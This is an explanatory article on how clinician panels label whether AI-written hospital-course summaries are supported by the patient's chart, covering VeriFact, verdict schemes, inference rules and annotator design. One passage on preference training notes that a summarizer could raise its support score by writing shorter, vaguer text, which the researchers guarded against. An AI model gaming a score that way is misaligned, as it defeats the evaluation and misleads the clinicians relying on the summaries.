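# Clinician panels that label whether AI-written medical text is supported by the patient's chart

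## What the panel decides, and why its labels are needed

Hospitals have begun to use language models to draft documents about their patients, and some of what the models write has no basis in the patient's records. Researchers use panels of clinicians to measure how much. Each panel member takes a list of statements from the document, searches the records, and decides whether they support each statement. The researchers then combine the members' decisions into one label per statement. These labels serve as the correct answers for measuring how often a model invents facts, or how many of those inventions checking software catches.

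### The chart and the hospital course

A patient's chart is a hospital's electronic record of their care, including notes by doctors and nurses, reports on scans and heart tracings, test results, and medication lists. One long or complicated stay can produce hundreds of notes, according to *What's in a Summary?* (2021), the paper that introduced hospital-course summarization as a task for software.

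When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor condenses the chart into a discharge summary for the people who take over the care, such as the family doctor or a nursing facility. According to the University of California, San Francisco's *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Demonstration Projects 2025*, hospital software can fill in parts of the summary, such as the medication list and referrals, but the doctor still has to write the narrative by hand. The core of that narrative is the "brief hospital course", which *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes as an account of what the staff did during the stay and why, plus any follow-up the patient needs. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, estimates in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) that each summary takes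 her 15 to 30 minutes.

Stanford tried to save some of that time with MedAgentBrief, a tool it ran on a 24-bed unit for ten weeks from August 2025. According to TechTarget, the model drafted a summary from the patient's history, physical examination and latest note, then revised it against the other notes in date order and added citations. Physicians received the drafts by email, could ignore them, and used them in 57% of 384 discharges. The unit kept the tool for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar product from the company that supplies Stanford's record system.

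A physician is supposed to correct such a draft before signing it, but how many errors this catches is uncertain. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) discusses a trial in which resident physicians edited hospital courses for 100 admissions. Confabulations, meaning invented details, remained in the model-written texts after the editing. The residents had ten minutes to review each record and three minutes to edit, and they did not know the patients, so the trial may understate what an unhurried doctor would find. But doctors are usually hurried, and a hospital that relies on them to catch errors needs to know roughly how many the drafts contain.

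### One summary, thirty claims

VeriFact, a system from Stanford, checks text about a patient against that patient's chart. The paper on it, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), includes an example of a model-written hospital course for a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. He arrives with nausea and abdominal pain, and imaging shows gallstones. He goes into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure that infection can cause, and needs vasopressors, drugs that raise it. Doctors put a breathing tube into his windpipe (intubation), pass an endoscope down to the bile duct (ERCP), find pus and stones, and place a stent. He recovers and leaves intensive care. The text is fluent, and a doctor who had never met the man would probably find nothing odd in it.

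Chung and colleagues had a language model split this text into 30 atomic claims, short sentences that each make a single assertion. One claim is that the patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. This is quick to check by searching the notes, because an attending physician wrote that the patient has a history of COPD.

Another claim is that the patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". The nurses had written that the intubation was for the procedure, and that the tube came out shortly after the patient returned to the intensive care unit, so the summary gives the wrong cause for an intubation that did happen. In the original text, a single phrase about septic shock explained both the vasopressors and the intubation, but the notes supported it only for the vasopressors. The mistake could matter to the next doctor, since a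 tube placed for a procedure suggests a less severe illness than one placed because the patient was deteriorating.

The verdicts printed with this example come from VeriFact's own software, not from clinicians: 27 claims supported, two not supported, and one, about vomiting, that the software found nowhere in the evidence it had retrieved. A panel faces the same decisions, which take some medical judgement. A clinician might hesitate over the intubation claim, because doctors can choose to intubate for an ERCP partly because the patient is unstable. A claim can also be supported without matching the chart's wording. In one of the sample cases that Chung and colleagues wrote into their software's instructions, "severe cardiac disease" counts as supported by a heart scan showing that the left ventricle pumps out only 23% of its blood with each beat. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues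 that a checker that flags every claim not explicitly stated in the source greatly overestimates hallucination, because it treats sound clinical inference as fabrication. The main reason to have clinicians do the labelling is to distinguish sound inference from fabrication.

### Support, truth and completeness

A support label shows only whether the panel found that the patient's chart supports the text. The panel does not examine the patient or consider what the text should have included.

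Charts contain mistakes. Chung and colleagues list misdiagnosis, miscommunication and the copying of outdated text among the causes, and they point out that an error can persist in old notes after someone has corrected it in newer ones. If the attending physician was wrong about the COPD, a panel would still label the false claim Supported. Charts also omit things that are true. The man with cholangitis may well have vomited before he came to hospital without anyone writing it down. A model that had only the chart to work from could at best have guessed this, but a doctor who has talked to the patient and the ward staff can write many true sentences that no available note confirms. Chung and colleagues therefore treat a statement that the chart does not mention as either a hallucination or new information, and the label alone does not show which it is.

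The panel can't catch omissions, because it sees only the statements in the text. In the Stanford pilot, physicians who gave feedback on 100 drafts reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One draft correctly reported that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A panel checking the statement about the switch against the chart would have had no reason to object. A physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk. Ten physicians who commented on a chart-summary tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

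Completeness and support can also conflict. In the trial that Subramanian and Rosner discuss, reviewers rated the model-written hospital courses as more complete than the physicians' own but also found more confabulations in them. Conversely, a summary that says very little will get an excellent support score. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer well-supported summaries. They compared two candidate summaries only if the number of checkable claims in them differed by six or fewer, since otherwise the model could have improved its score by writing shorter and vaguer text. Measuring completeness directly requires a different kind of reference. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) assesses summaries against key facts that clinicians define for the purpose.

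### From verdicts to reference labels

A verdict is one annotator's label for one statement. In VeriFact's scheme, the choices are Supported, Not Supported (roughly, the chart contradicts the statement or backs only part of it) and Not Addressed (the chart does not mention it). Clinicians often disagree, so researchers collect several verdicts and take a majority vote, the verdict that more than half of the annotators gave. If there is no majority, more clinicians review the statement, which is called adjudication. The final verdict is the reference label. Many papers call it "ground truth", which slightly overstates what Chung and colleagues describe as average clinician judgement.

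The most direct use of reference labels is to estimate a model's error rate by labeling a sample of its statements and counting the share that the chart does not support. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) addresses this kind of measurement for medical summaries. But panels are slow, so it is tempting to replace them with an automatic judge, a language model prompted to give the verdicts a clinician would give. *Artificial Authority* cites an experiment in which such a judge rated a clinical summary in 22 seconds, while a physician took about ten minutes.

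Automatic judges also disagree, both with each other and with themselves. Liu and colleagues measured the share of Not Supported claims in summaries before and after their training. It fell from 10.7% to 1.9% by their own checker, and from 11.6% to 6.4% by a second judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both judges found an improvement, but their final error rates differ by a factor of more than three. The lower figure is less trustworthy because Liu and colleagues had used the same checker to train the summarizer, but these results don't establish that 6.4% is correct either. Chung and colleagues publish a case in which VeriFact's judge gave contradictory labels to the claim that a patient's confusion came from taking the sleeping pill Ambien in place of methadone. The judge returned Not Supported when the seven retrieved facts were ordered by relevance, and Supported when the same facts were ordered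 by time.

Researchers use reference labels to test such judges. They run the judge on statements that a panel has already labelled and count how often the judge and the panel agree, as Chung and colleagues did with VeriFact.

The same labels can also be used to train a checker and to measure how far to trust it. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 9,217 statements that clinicians had labelled, and set aside statements from other patients for tuning and testing. On the tuning set, only about 29% of the checker's most confident Not Supported flags were correct, and those flags covered about 18% of the claims that clinicians had labelled Not Supported. Because the clinicians' labels showed that so many flags were wrong, Liu and colleagues did not treat a single flag as an established error. They used the checker only to compare whole summaries, where mistakes on individual claims matter less.

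### VeriFact-BHC

The labels Liu and colleagues used come from VeriFact-BHC, the public dataset the Stanford group built to test VeriFact. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) documents its current release. The dataset covers 100 patients drawn at random from those in MIMIC-III with enough notes. MIMIC-III is a collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, dating from 2001 to 2012. It holds mainly intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports, and lacks notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department and outpatient clinics. The median patient has 25 notes of around 375 words each, so an annotator had roughly 9,000 words to search.

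For every patient, the dataset contains two hospital courses. A doctor wrote one at the time, as part of the real discharge summary, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the other. Chung and colleagues removed the discharge summary from the chart they gave to annotators, who would otherwise have been checking the doctor's text against itself. To produce its version, the model first summarized each note in at most four sentences, working in pieces if the note was long. It then went through these summaries in date order, updating a single running account and compressing it whenever it grew beyond roughly 750 words. Each step discards detail, and the real reason for an intubation could easily drop out.

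The model-written courses are short, with a median of 164 words against 334 for the doctors' own. Chung and colleagues did little to improve them, because they were not studying summary writing, and the model dates from 2024. The dataset is therefore better evidence of how clinicians label than of how often a current model errs. The doctors could draw on the missing ward notes and on bedside conversations, so a larger share of what they wrote has no support in the chart. This does not necessarily mean it is wrong.

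Chung and colleagues split both texts into statements in two ways, as whole sentences and as atomic claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and further clinicians settled cases where all three chose different labels.

The January 2025 preprint reports 13,290 statements, made up of 9,108 atomic claims and 4,182 sentences. The final paper, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, reports 13,070, as does the dataset release, which the group updated in August 2026 to match. The release notes do not explain the difference of 220, but the release drops statements that occur twice in the same document, which may account for it. VeriFact's best agreement with the reference labels is 92.7% in the preprint, and HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the journal version. The detailed table of agreement between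 clinicians and the total of 1,618 hours they spent labelling come from the preprint and refer to its larger set of statements.

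## Choosing the unit of text and defining the verdicts

Before clinicians start labelling, researchers have to decide how much text each label covers, what the labels mean, and how far annotators may infer beyond the chart's wording. Changing the unit of text or the rule on inference can more than triple the error rate measured on the same summary.

### Sentences, claims and marked spans

Giving a whole summary a single label takes little effort, but if clinicians label the cholangitis summary "unfaithful", readers can't tell which of its 30 claims is wrong. Annotators also tend to disagree about whole summaries. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) describes how this disagreement pushed researchers towards smaller units.

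Sentences are an obvious smaller unit, because software can find them without rewriting anything. But the first of the six sentences in the cholangitis summary makes nine claims: the patient was a 77-year-old man, he came in with acute cholangitis, he had nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain, and he had a history of coronary artery disease, atrial fibrillation, cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) and COPD. VeriFact's software labelled seven of these Supported, the cardiomyopathy Not Supported, and the vomiting Not Addressed. A clinician who has to give the whole sentence one label has no good option, which is why Chung and colleagues call the task underspecified.

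The unit also changes the error rate. By the software's verdicts, the chart does not support three of the 30 claims, or 10%. Those three claims are in two of the six sentences, so 33% of the sentences contain an unsupported claim. The choice of unit affects comparisons between authors too. The median model-written hospital course in VeriFact-BHC has 28 claims in 8 sentences, while the median doctor-written one has 49 claims in 24 sentences. Because the model puts more claims in each sentence, a larger share of its sentences would tend to contain an unsupported claim even if both authors had the same error rate per claim.

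Many sentences in doctors' notes are not assertions. Chung and colleagues had a language model flag commands, questions, fragments and vague statements, and a clinician reviewed the results. In the human-written hospital courses, 19.8% of sentences failed this validity check, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims. Most of the failures were incomplete or vague. Doctors write in lists and bullet points, which confuse sentence-splitting software, and they write down plans and open questions. One example in the model's instructions is "Found to be supratherapeutic", which means that the level of some drug was too high. The drug isn't named, so a reviewer can't tell from the chart whether the statement is supported. The check was fairly lenient, because a sentence with several claims passed if any one of them was valid.

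Atomic claims pass so often because a language model rewrites the text into complete sentences, but the rewriting can also introduce errors. One model-written summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, and then reported that these tests showed no sign of three conditions. The extraction model produced the claim "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis." An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye. Four tests and three conditions can form twelve pairs, many of them nonsense. If an annotator rejects the claim, the error counts against the summarizer even though the extraction model made it, with the summary's loose grammar contributing.

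How often this happens depends on the model that does the splitting. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, compared several models on clinical notes. Google's Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3, from the same family as VeriFact's splitter, produced fewer facts, and those were inconsistent. Newer models may well do better, but switching to one changes how the text is split, which, as Chung and colleagues point out, requires new labels from clinicians.

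Adams and colleagues split the summaries by hand. They found single medical terms too small and noisy, and sentences too coarse, so they settled on "summary elements", which are medical concepts or actions such as "discharged to home". Each summary had about 27. They highlighted the elements in the text, so the annotator sees each one in its original sentence and no rewriting can distort it. Doing this by hand was manageable for 29 summaries but would be slow for thousands.

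Annotators can also find the errors themselves. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students read summaries written for patients and marked each error. Each span they marked covered one error and was the shortest run of words that had to be replaced to make the statement correct. In the phrase "transitioned you to oral oxycodone", they marked only "oxycodone" if the patient had switched to a different oral drug, and the whole phrase if there had been no switch at all.

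Marked spans show an editor what to fix, but annotators struggle to agree on which words to mark. Spans also don't directly give an error rate, because annotators don't count the correct statements. Hegselmann and colleagues instead report errors per summary. They found 2.60 for a version of Meta's Llama 2 and 1.55 after they removed unsupported facts from its training examples. These counts are hard to compare between models that write summaries of different lengths.

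Atomic claims are probably the best of these units for estimating error rates. Clinicians also agree more often when labeling claims than when labeling sentences. But annotators should be able to see the sentence each claim came from. Chung and colleagues showed clinicians only the statement, and did not tell them whether a doctor or a model had written the summary. This protects against bias towards doctors' writing, but clinicians can't catch the splitter's mistakes without seeing the original sentence.

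### Defining the verdicts

Chung and colleagues define their three verdicts in terms of the EHR, the electronic health record:

- **Supported** statements "must be fully supported by the patient's EHR".
- **Not Supported** statements are "not supported, partially supported, or contradicted by the EHR".
- **Not Addressed** statements are "not mentioned in the EHR".

The label Not Supported covers errors that differ greatly in seriousness. Suppose a summary states that a patient takes 81 mg of aspirin a day. If the notes mention aspirin but no dose, the claim is labeled Not Supported even though it has partial support. It gets the same label if a doctor stopped the aspirin because of bleeding, in which case the chart contradicts the claim and a reader who believes it could harm the patient.

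The line between the two negative verdicts, Not Supported and Not Addressed, is also unclear, because in ordinary English a claim that no note mentions is "not supported". In the cholangitis example, VeriFact's software labelled the cardiomyopathy Not Supported on the grounds that the retrieved notes did not mention it, but that is the definition of Not Addressed. Lists cause a similar difficulty. In a sample case that Chung and colleagues wrote for the software, a patient's known allergies are latex and the antibiotic cefazolin, and the claim is that the patient is allergic to penicillin. Their answer is Not Addressed, but a clinician who assumes that the allergy list is complete could reasonably choose Not Supported.

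Merging the two negative verdicts, Not Supported and Not Addressed, removes the need to tell them apart. When Chung and colleagues did this, their software's agreement with the clinicians on doctor-written text rose by 10–15%, because the software had often chosen Not Supported where the clinicians chose Not Addressed. Merging would also prevent three-way splits. In the preprint, all three clinicians chose different verdicts for 478 statements. With only two labels, each of those would become a two-to-one vote against support.

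But the two verdicts call for different responses. A doctor who sees a contradiction should correct the text. If the chart doesn't address a statement, the doctor might ask the patient, and may find that the statement is true and belongs in the record. The distinction matters especially for the doctor-written texts in VeriFact-BHC, given the gaps in MIMIC-III. Researchers can merge the two labels later, but splitting a combined label would require clinicians to label the text again. It therefore makes sense to collect both and report results with the labels separate and merged.

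Adams and colleagues used a different set of labels. Six clinicians assessed hospital courses that an older type of summarization model wrote for patients with HIV. They labeled a summary element Not in Notes if it didn't appear in the notes. If it did, they checked for Incorrect details, which conflict with the notes, and Missing details, which are omissions that could mislead a reader about what happened. They graded Incorrect and Missing errors as critical if they could harm the patient's present or future treatment, and as minor otherwise.

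The clinicians found mistakes in 18% of elements: 11% were Incorrect, 3% Missing and 4% Not in Notes. They graded 57% of the Incorrect details as critical, compared with 37% of the Missing ones. Wholly invented details were thus less common than real details attached to the wrong thing, as with the cholangitis patient's intubation. In one summary, the model attributed 500 cc of outflow to the wrong catheter.

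The Missing label also covers some statements that are accurate but misleading. One summary described a patient as walking independently but left out the walker he needed. Another described a patient as being on day 2 of 9 of pneumonia treatment but left out the date of the note. An annotator who searched the chart for "day 2 of 9" would probably find it and choose Supported. The label applies only to missing details about something the summary mentions, so it does not cover other omissions.

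Hegselmann and colleagues used eleven labels. Nine are for unsupported facts, which the annotators sorted by content: condition, procedure, medication, time, location, number, name, word, and other. The tenth is for facts that the source contradicts. The eleventh, Incorrect fact, is for statements that conflict with general medical knowledge, such as telling a patient who has just had a seizure that they can keep driving. VeriFact has no equivalent of this last label because it checks text only against the chart.

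Sorting by content shows what kinds of detail a model tends to invent, but more labels create more borderline cases. Agreement between annotators' spans was much lower when the labels also had to match. The guideline also classes some contradictions as unsupported facts. One of its examples of an unsupported condition is a summary reporting no blood clots in the leg when the ultrasound had found one. Annotators who were unsure chose whichever label came first in the list, and Contradicted fact is second from last, so counts of contradictions in this dataset are probably too low. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* that other projects may define hallucination differently.

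The table shows roughly how the three schemes handle the same situations.

| Situation | Chung and colleagues | Adams and colleagues | Hegselmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart does not mention the claim | Not Addressed | Not in Notes | Unsupported, by content |
| The chart contradicts the claim | Not Supported | Incorrect | Contradicted, sometimes Unsupported |
| The chart backs only part of the claim | Not Supported | Incorrect or Missing | Only the unsupported words get a label |
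| The claim is accurate but leaves out a detail that changes its meaning | Usually Supported | Missing | No label |
| The claim conflicts with medical knowledge | No separate label | No separate label | Incorrect |

### How much clinical inference to allow

None of these labels defines what counts as support when the claim and the chart use different words. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, count inferred diagnoses as hallucinations if the source record does not explicitly contain them. *Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* (2024) describes a more permissive system. If the record lists nitroprusside, the system accepts the claim that the patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. It finds the drug in the record and looks up its class in a separate store of medical knowledge.

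The rule for what counts as supported can matter more than the model under test. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, an April 2026 paper from the company Augnito, a language model wrote a clinical note from each of 100 transcripts of doctor visits, and an automatic judge checked the notes under two sets of instructions. The judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average when told to flag anything that nobody had explicitly said, and 9.1% when told to accept paraphrase and reasonable clinical inference. Human annotators flagged 10.4%, so they probably accepted at least two thirds of the claims that the judge flagged under the stricter instructions.

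Many of those flags were plainly wrong. The literal judge rejected two terms that no clinician would call fabrications: "lisinopril", because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril, and "retrosternal radiation", where the patient had described pain going up into his chest.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the permissive judge. Augnito changed more than the inference rule. The second judge also had access to medical reference databases and had to compare each claim with every part of the visit. The judge and the humans could also have similar averages without flagging the same claims. The paper does not state how many people labelled the notes, and its acknowledgments name only one doctor for manual verification.

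Some of the inferences that the permissive judge accepted also go rather far beyond what the doctor said. In the published example, a man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks, has taken ibuprofen daily for six months, and thinks his father had ulcers. The doctor orders tests. The model's note lists "peptic ulcer disease" as a diagnosis, and the judge accepts it, although the doctor had only reason to suspect an ulcer and never diagnosed one. The judge also accepts a plan to consider referral to a specialist, on the grounds that guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentioned it. Suggesting a referral can be useful in a draft note, but a hospital course records what happened, so a plan that nobody made would be a fabrication there.

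The same note contains an error that is easy to mistake for a translation into medical terms. The patient had smoked for about fifteen years, and the model wrote "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack of cigarettes a day for a year, but nobody in the visit mentioned how many he smoked.

A sensible rule between these positions is that annotators should use medical knowledge to interpret facts in the chart, but not to add facts about the patient. One way to apply it is to ask whether the recorded facts would be hard to explain if the claim were false. By this test, nitroprusside in the medication record supports "received a vasodilator". Stomach pain and ibuprofen support "possible peptic ulcer disease" but not "peptic ulcer disease", because gastritis or reflux could explain them just as well.

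### Three hard cases

In the "severe cardiac disease" sample case from Chung and colleagues, the scan showed an ejection fraction of 23%. A healthy heart's is above 50%, and a figure this low would be very hard to explain in someone without severe heart disease, so the claim is Supported. The figure does not support a claim that blocked arteries caused the weakness, since other diseases can also cause it. Similarly, the cholangitis patient's coronary disease and atrial fibrillation are not enough to establish cardiomyopathy, because many people have both without it.

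Doctors also commonly suspect a diagnosis on day one and exclude it on day three. Suppose a breathless patient's early notes repeatedly mention pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and then a CT scan shows none. An annotator who searches for "embolism" will find plenty of matches and may stop before reaching the scan. "The patient had a pulmonary embolism" is Not Supported, but "Doctors suspected a pulmonary embolism on admission" is Supported, even after the scan. A careless summarizer or splitter can easily drop the word "suspected", which turns a supported claim into an unsupported one.

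Copied notes are harder to judge because doctors often begin a daily note by copying the previous day's, so an outdated statement can appear many times. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a summary repeated the phrase "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, but the patient was gravely ill by discharge, and the clinicians labelled the phrase Incorrect. Adams and colleagues also note that a single matching laboratory value can give false reassurance if later tests have superseded it, so the annotator has to keep reading after finding a match.

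The latest note in a chart isn't always the most reliable, because it may have been copied from an earlier one. If a nurse writes on Tuesday that she has removed a central line (a tube into a large vein), but the doctor's note on Wednesday, copied from Monday's, still lists it, Tuesday's entry is the better evidence. Annotators sometimes can't tell which entry was copied, and the optional "Uncertain/unclear" box on VeriFact's labelling screen would suit such cases.

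### A model guideline

The following rules would settle the cases above for a panel that labels hospital courses. They keep VeriFact's three verdicts, but the panel separately records why a statement is Not Supported.

1. **Check the claim itself.** Read it beside its original sentence. If it is not an assertion, or if the splitter has changed its meaning, mark it Invalid and give no verdict. The echocardiogram and the orbital cellulitis belong here.
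2. **Choose Supported** if the chart contains the whole claim in any wording, or contains facts that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. An ejection fraction of 23% supports "severe cardiac disease".
3. **Do not fill gaps with medical knowledge.** A drug, dose, quantity, date, test, cause or plan needs its own basis in the chart. Fifteen years of smoking does not support "15 pack-years".
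4. **Match the degree of certainty.** A suspected embolism supports "suspected embolism", and never "embolism".
5. **Match the time.** Judge an event by whether it happened when the claim places it. Judge a diagnosis by everything known at discharge, so that a later exclusion overrides an early suspicion.
6. **Read past the first match.** Do not count copies as extra evidence. When entries conflict, prefer a fresh observation or an explicit correction to copied text, whichever is later. If you cannot tell them apart, choose the likelier verdict and tick Unclear.
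7. **Choose Not Supported** if the chart conflicts with the claim or backs only part of it, and record which. "Took 81 mg of aspirin" is partial if the notes give no dose, and contradicted if the doctor had stopped the drug.
8. **Choose Not Addressed** if nothing in the chart confirms or conflicts with any part of the claim. A penicillin allergy that is merely absent from the allergy list is Not Addressed. If a doctor wrote "no other drug allergies", it is Not Supported.

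## Recruiting clinicians and running the labelling

Once researchers have a guideline, they have to recruit and train annotators to apply it, divide the patients among them, and decide what each annotator sees on the screen. All of these choices can change the labels.

### Choosing the annotators

The 25 clinicians who labelled VeriFact-BHC came from anesthesiology, pediatrics, internal medicine, general practice, neurology, emergency medicine and critical care. They had practised for 5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 9.2 years, which means that most were early in their careers and a few had decades of experience.

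All 25 annotators were also authors of the study. This made recruitment simple, and because Chung and colleagues enrolled no outside participants and used de-identified records, they did not need approval from an ethics board. However, the annotators weren't independent of the software they were helping to test. The paper has only 29 authors, so some of the annotators probably also worked on VeriFact. The labelling screen didn't show them the software's verdicts, so they couldn't copy those. But people who have spent months discussing how a program should treat partial support may come to label statements the way it does, which would overstate how closely the software agrees with clinicians in general.

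The panel was also less varied than the list of specialties suggests, since all but four of the authors give Stanford's anesthesiology department as an affiliation. Anesthesiologists work with ventilators and vasopressors every day, so they are a reasonable match for intensive care notes, but they would be a worse match for notes from a cancer clinic.

In *Natural language processing for the assessment of cardiovascular disease comorbidities*, Berman, Biery and colleagues (2021) kept labelling separate from software development. In their cardio-Canary project, they built software that finds five conditions, including diabetes and stroke, in clinical notes. The four internists who labelled the notes did not help build the software, and its designer did not see their labels for the test notes.

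Outside recruits are harder to keep. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* describes a Belgian study that recruited 33 clinicians from three hospitals and two associations of general practitioners. One dropped out because of login problems and another for lack of time. Of the 31 who finished, 13 were general practitioners, the doctors who receive discharge letters. This fits the principle that evaluators should resemble the people who will use the model, which appears in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 142 studies. The principle makes most sense for judging whether a summary is useful, whereas for support labels it matters more that annotators can search a chart and understand what they find.

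### When specialty knowledge matters

*Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* reviews 33 studies that tested models against human labels. Clinicians did the labelling in 22 of them, and trained non-experts such as medical students and researchers did it in 10. The remaining study gave no details.

Xie, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) mixed clinicians with non-clinicians in *Extracting seizure frequency from epilepsy clinic notes*. Seven annotators were clinicians, ranging from nurse practitioners to senior physicians, and eight were graduate students or laboratory staff. Every group included at least one clinician and one non-clinician. The annotators read short passages from epilepsy notes and identified whether the patient had had recent seizures, how often they occurred, and when the last one was. Xie and colleagues found no difference in correctness between clinicians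 and non-clinicians.

This result is encouraging but narrow. The non-clinicians worked in epilepsy research, so they probably knew the vocabulary, and the questions covered facts that a specialist would normally write down. The measure of correctness is also partly circular, because most of the reference answers came from the annotators' own majority votes. Non-clinicians outnumbered clinicians overall, so they must have outnumbered them in at least one annotator group. If two non-clinicians in such a group misread a passage in the same way, the vote would have made their reading the correct answer and marked the clinician wrong.

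In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (November 2026), Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues had a medical student label 180 notes from the National Institutes of Health and a first-year radiology resident label 200 from Beth Israel Deaconess. A radiologist with more than 30 years of experience supervised both. The student and resident decided which of 29 conditions each patient had, some of which they could only infer from medications or test results. Only one person labelled each note, and the two worked on different hospitals' notes, so the study can't be used to compare their levels of training or to tell whether they would have agreed. The best of 46 language models matched their labels with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 72.5%. Some of the shortfall may be due to the annotators' mistakes rather than the model's.

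Checking a statement takes more expertise the further its wording is from the chart's. Anyone who knows the abbreviation can confirm that a patient has a history of COPD. Recognizing an ejection fraction of 23% as severe heart disease takes some clinical training, but not a cardiologist's. If a summary says that a lymphoma patient received rituximab and the notes list only "R-CHOP", a cancer doctor will know that the R stands for rituximab. A careful reader without that knowledge might search for the drug's name, find nothing, and choose Not Addressed.

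Knowledge therefore matters especially for negative verdicts. Before concluding that a chart never mentions kidney failure, an annotator has to know that "AKI", a creatinine of 4.2 or a note about dialysis would count as a mention. A fair test of non-clinicians would focus on cases like this and compare both clinicians and non-clinicians with reference labels that neither group produced. Until someone runs such a test on the kind of chart in question, it seems safer to use clinicians for hospital courses and send the few highly specialized statements to a specialist.

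### Training and a pilot round

Each of the cardio-Canary internists attended a two-hour training session and received individual feedback on their first 15 notes before formal labelling began. They also had written guidelines and a data-entry form for each condition. Two internists labelled each of the 200 test notes, and their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Training alone doesn't explain this agreement, because deciding whether a sentence mentions diabetes is much easier than deciding whether a chart supports a claim about why doctors intubated someone.

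A pilot round also tests the guideline. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to find the results of two dementia assessments, the MMSE and the CDR, in clinical notes. They asked 22 medically trained volunteers to review its answers. All the volunteers began with the same 20 notes, which trained them and gave the researchers a chance to clarify the questions on the form. The researchers left these notes out of the analysis, which is good practice because results on notes that shaped the instructions would look too good.

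Chung and colleagues gave their annotators three short definitions and a flowchart, and they describe no training session or pilot round. This is consistent with their aim of capturing average clinician judgement. They accept in the dataset's documentation that clinicians may differ in how they search, how they interpret notes and where they set the threshold for a label. Training would have reduced these differences, which the vote was supposed to average out.

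But some of that variety comes from unclear instructions rather than medical judgement, as when one clinician treats a missing dose as partial support and another ignores it. A pilot on three or four patients would probably have exposed the confusion between Not Supported and Not Addressed before it affected thousands of statements. I expect the trained panel to be more useful for measuring error rates, but annotators can learn the trainer's opinions from feedback, and agreement then rises whether or not the trainer is right. To limit this, the trainer should justify each correction by pointing to the guideline and a passage in the chart, and should change the guideline when annotators raise a good objection.

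Training can also cover where in the chart to look. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a procedure for checking model-written explanations of why a patient might return to the emergency department. If the explanation gives a heart rate of 120, the evaluator looks it up in the vital signs. If it cites "frequent prior visits", they count the visits in the previous two months. If it mentions homelessness, they check whether someone documented it, because the model may have inferred it from demographic data.

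### Assigning patients

Chung and colleagues randomly assigned 12 patients to each of 25 clinicians, so each of the 100 patients had three annotators. Each clinician labelled every statement about their patients, or roughly 1,600 statements.

Assigning whole patients saves reading, because a clinician who has learned one chart can use it to label about 130 statements. It also makes the comparison between doctors and the model fairer, because the same three clinicians labelled both hospital courses for a patient, and an unusually strict annotator was strict with both. Random assignment keeps annotators from choosing the easy charts and prevents the strictest annotators from being concentrated in one part of the dataset.

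The drawback is that one oversight can cause several wrong labels. An annotator who misses the nursing note about the cholangitis patient's intubation may mislabel the model's claim, the doctor's claim and both source sentences. The dataset's 13,000 statements therefore provide less information than they would if labelling errors were independent. Random assignment also ignores expertise, so three anesthesiologists could end up labelling statements about a patient with a rare neurological disease.

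It also makes individual annotators hard to compare. Twenty-five people form 300 possible pairs, and 100 patients with three annotators each produce 300 pairings, so two clinicians had one patient in common on average, and some had none. When a pair agreed poorly, the cause might have been one careless clinician or one confusing chart. The Belgian study avoided this by having all 31 clinicians evaluate the same 30 summaries, but it therefore covered only 30 letters. A compromise is to give everyone one or two patients in common and assign the rest at random.

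### Blinding and the loss of context

Annotators who distrust language models may search harder for mistakes in text they know a model wrote. VeriFact's researchers did not tell annotators who or what wrote the text, or whether a statement was a whole sentence or an atomic claim. Blinding should be more common. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported blinding, 20 were unblinded, and most of the rest gave no information.

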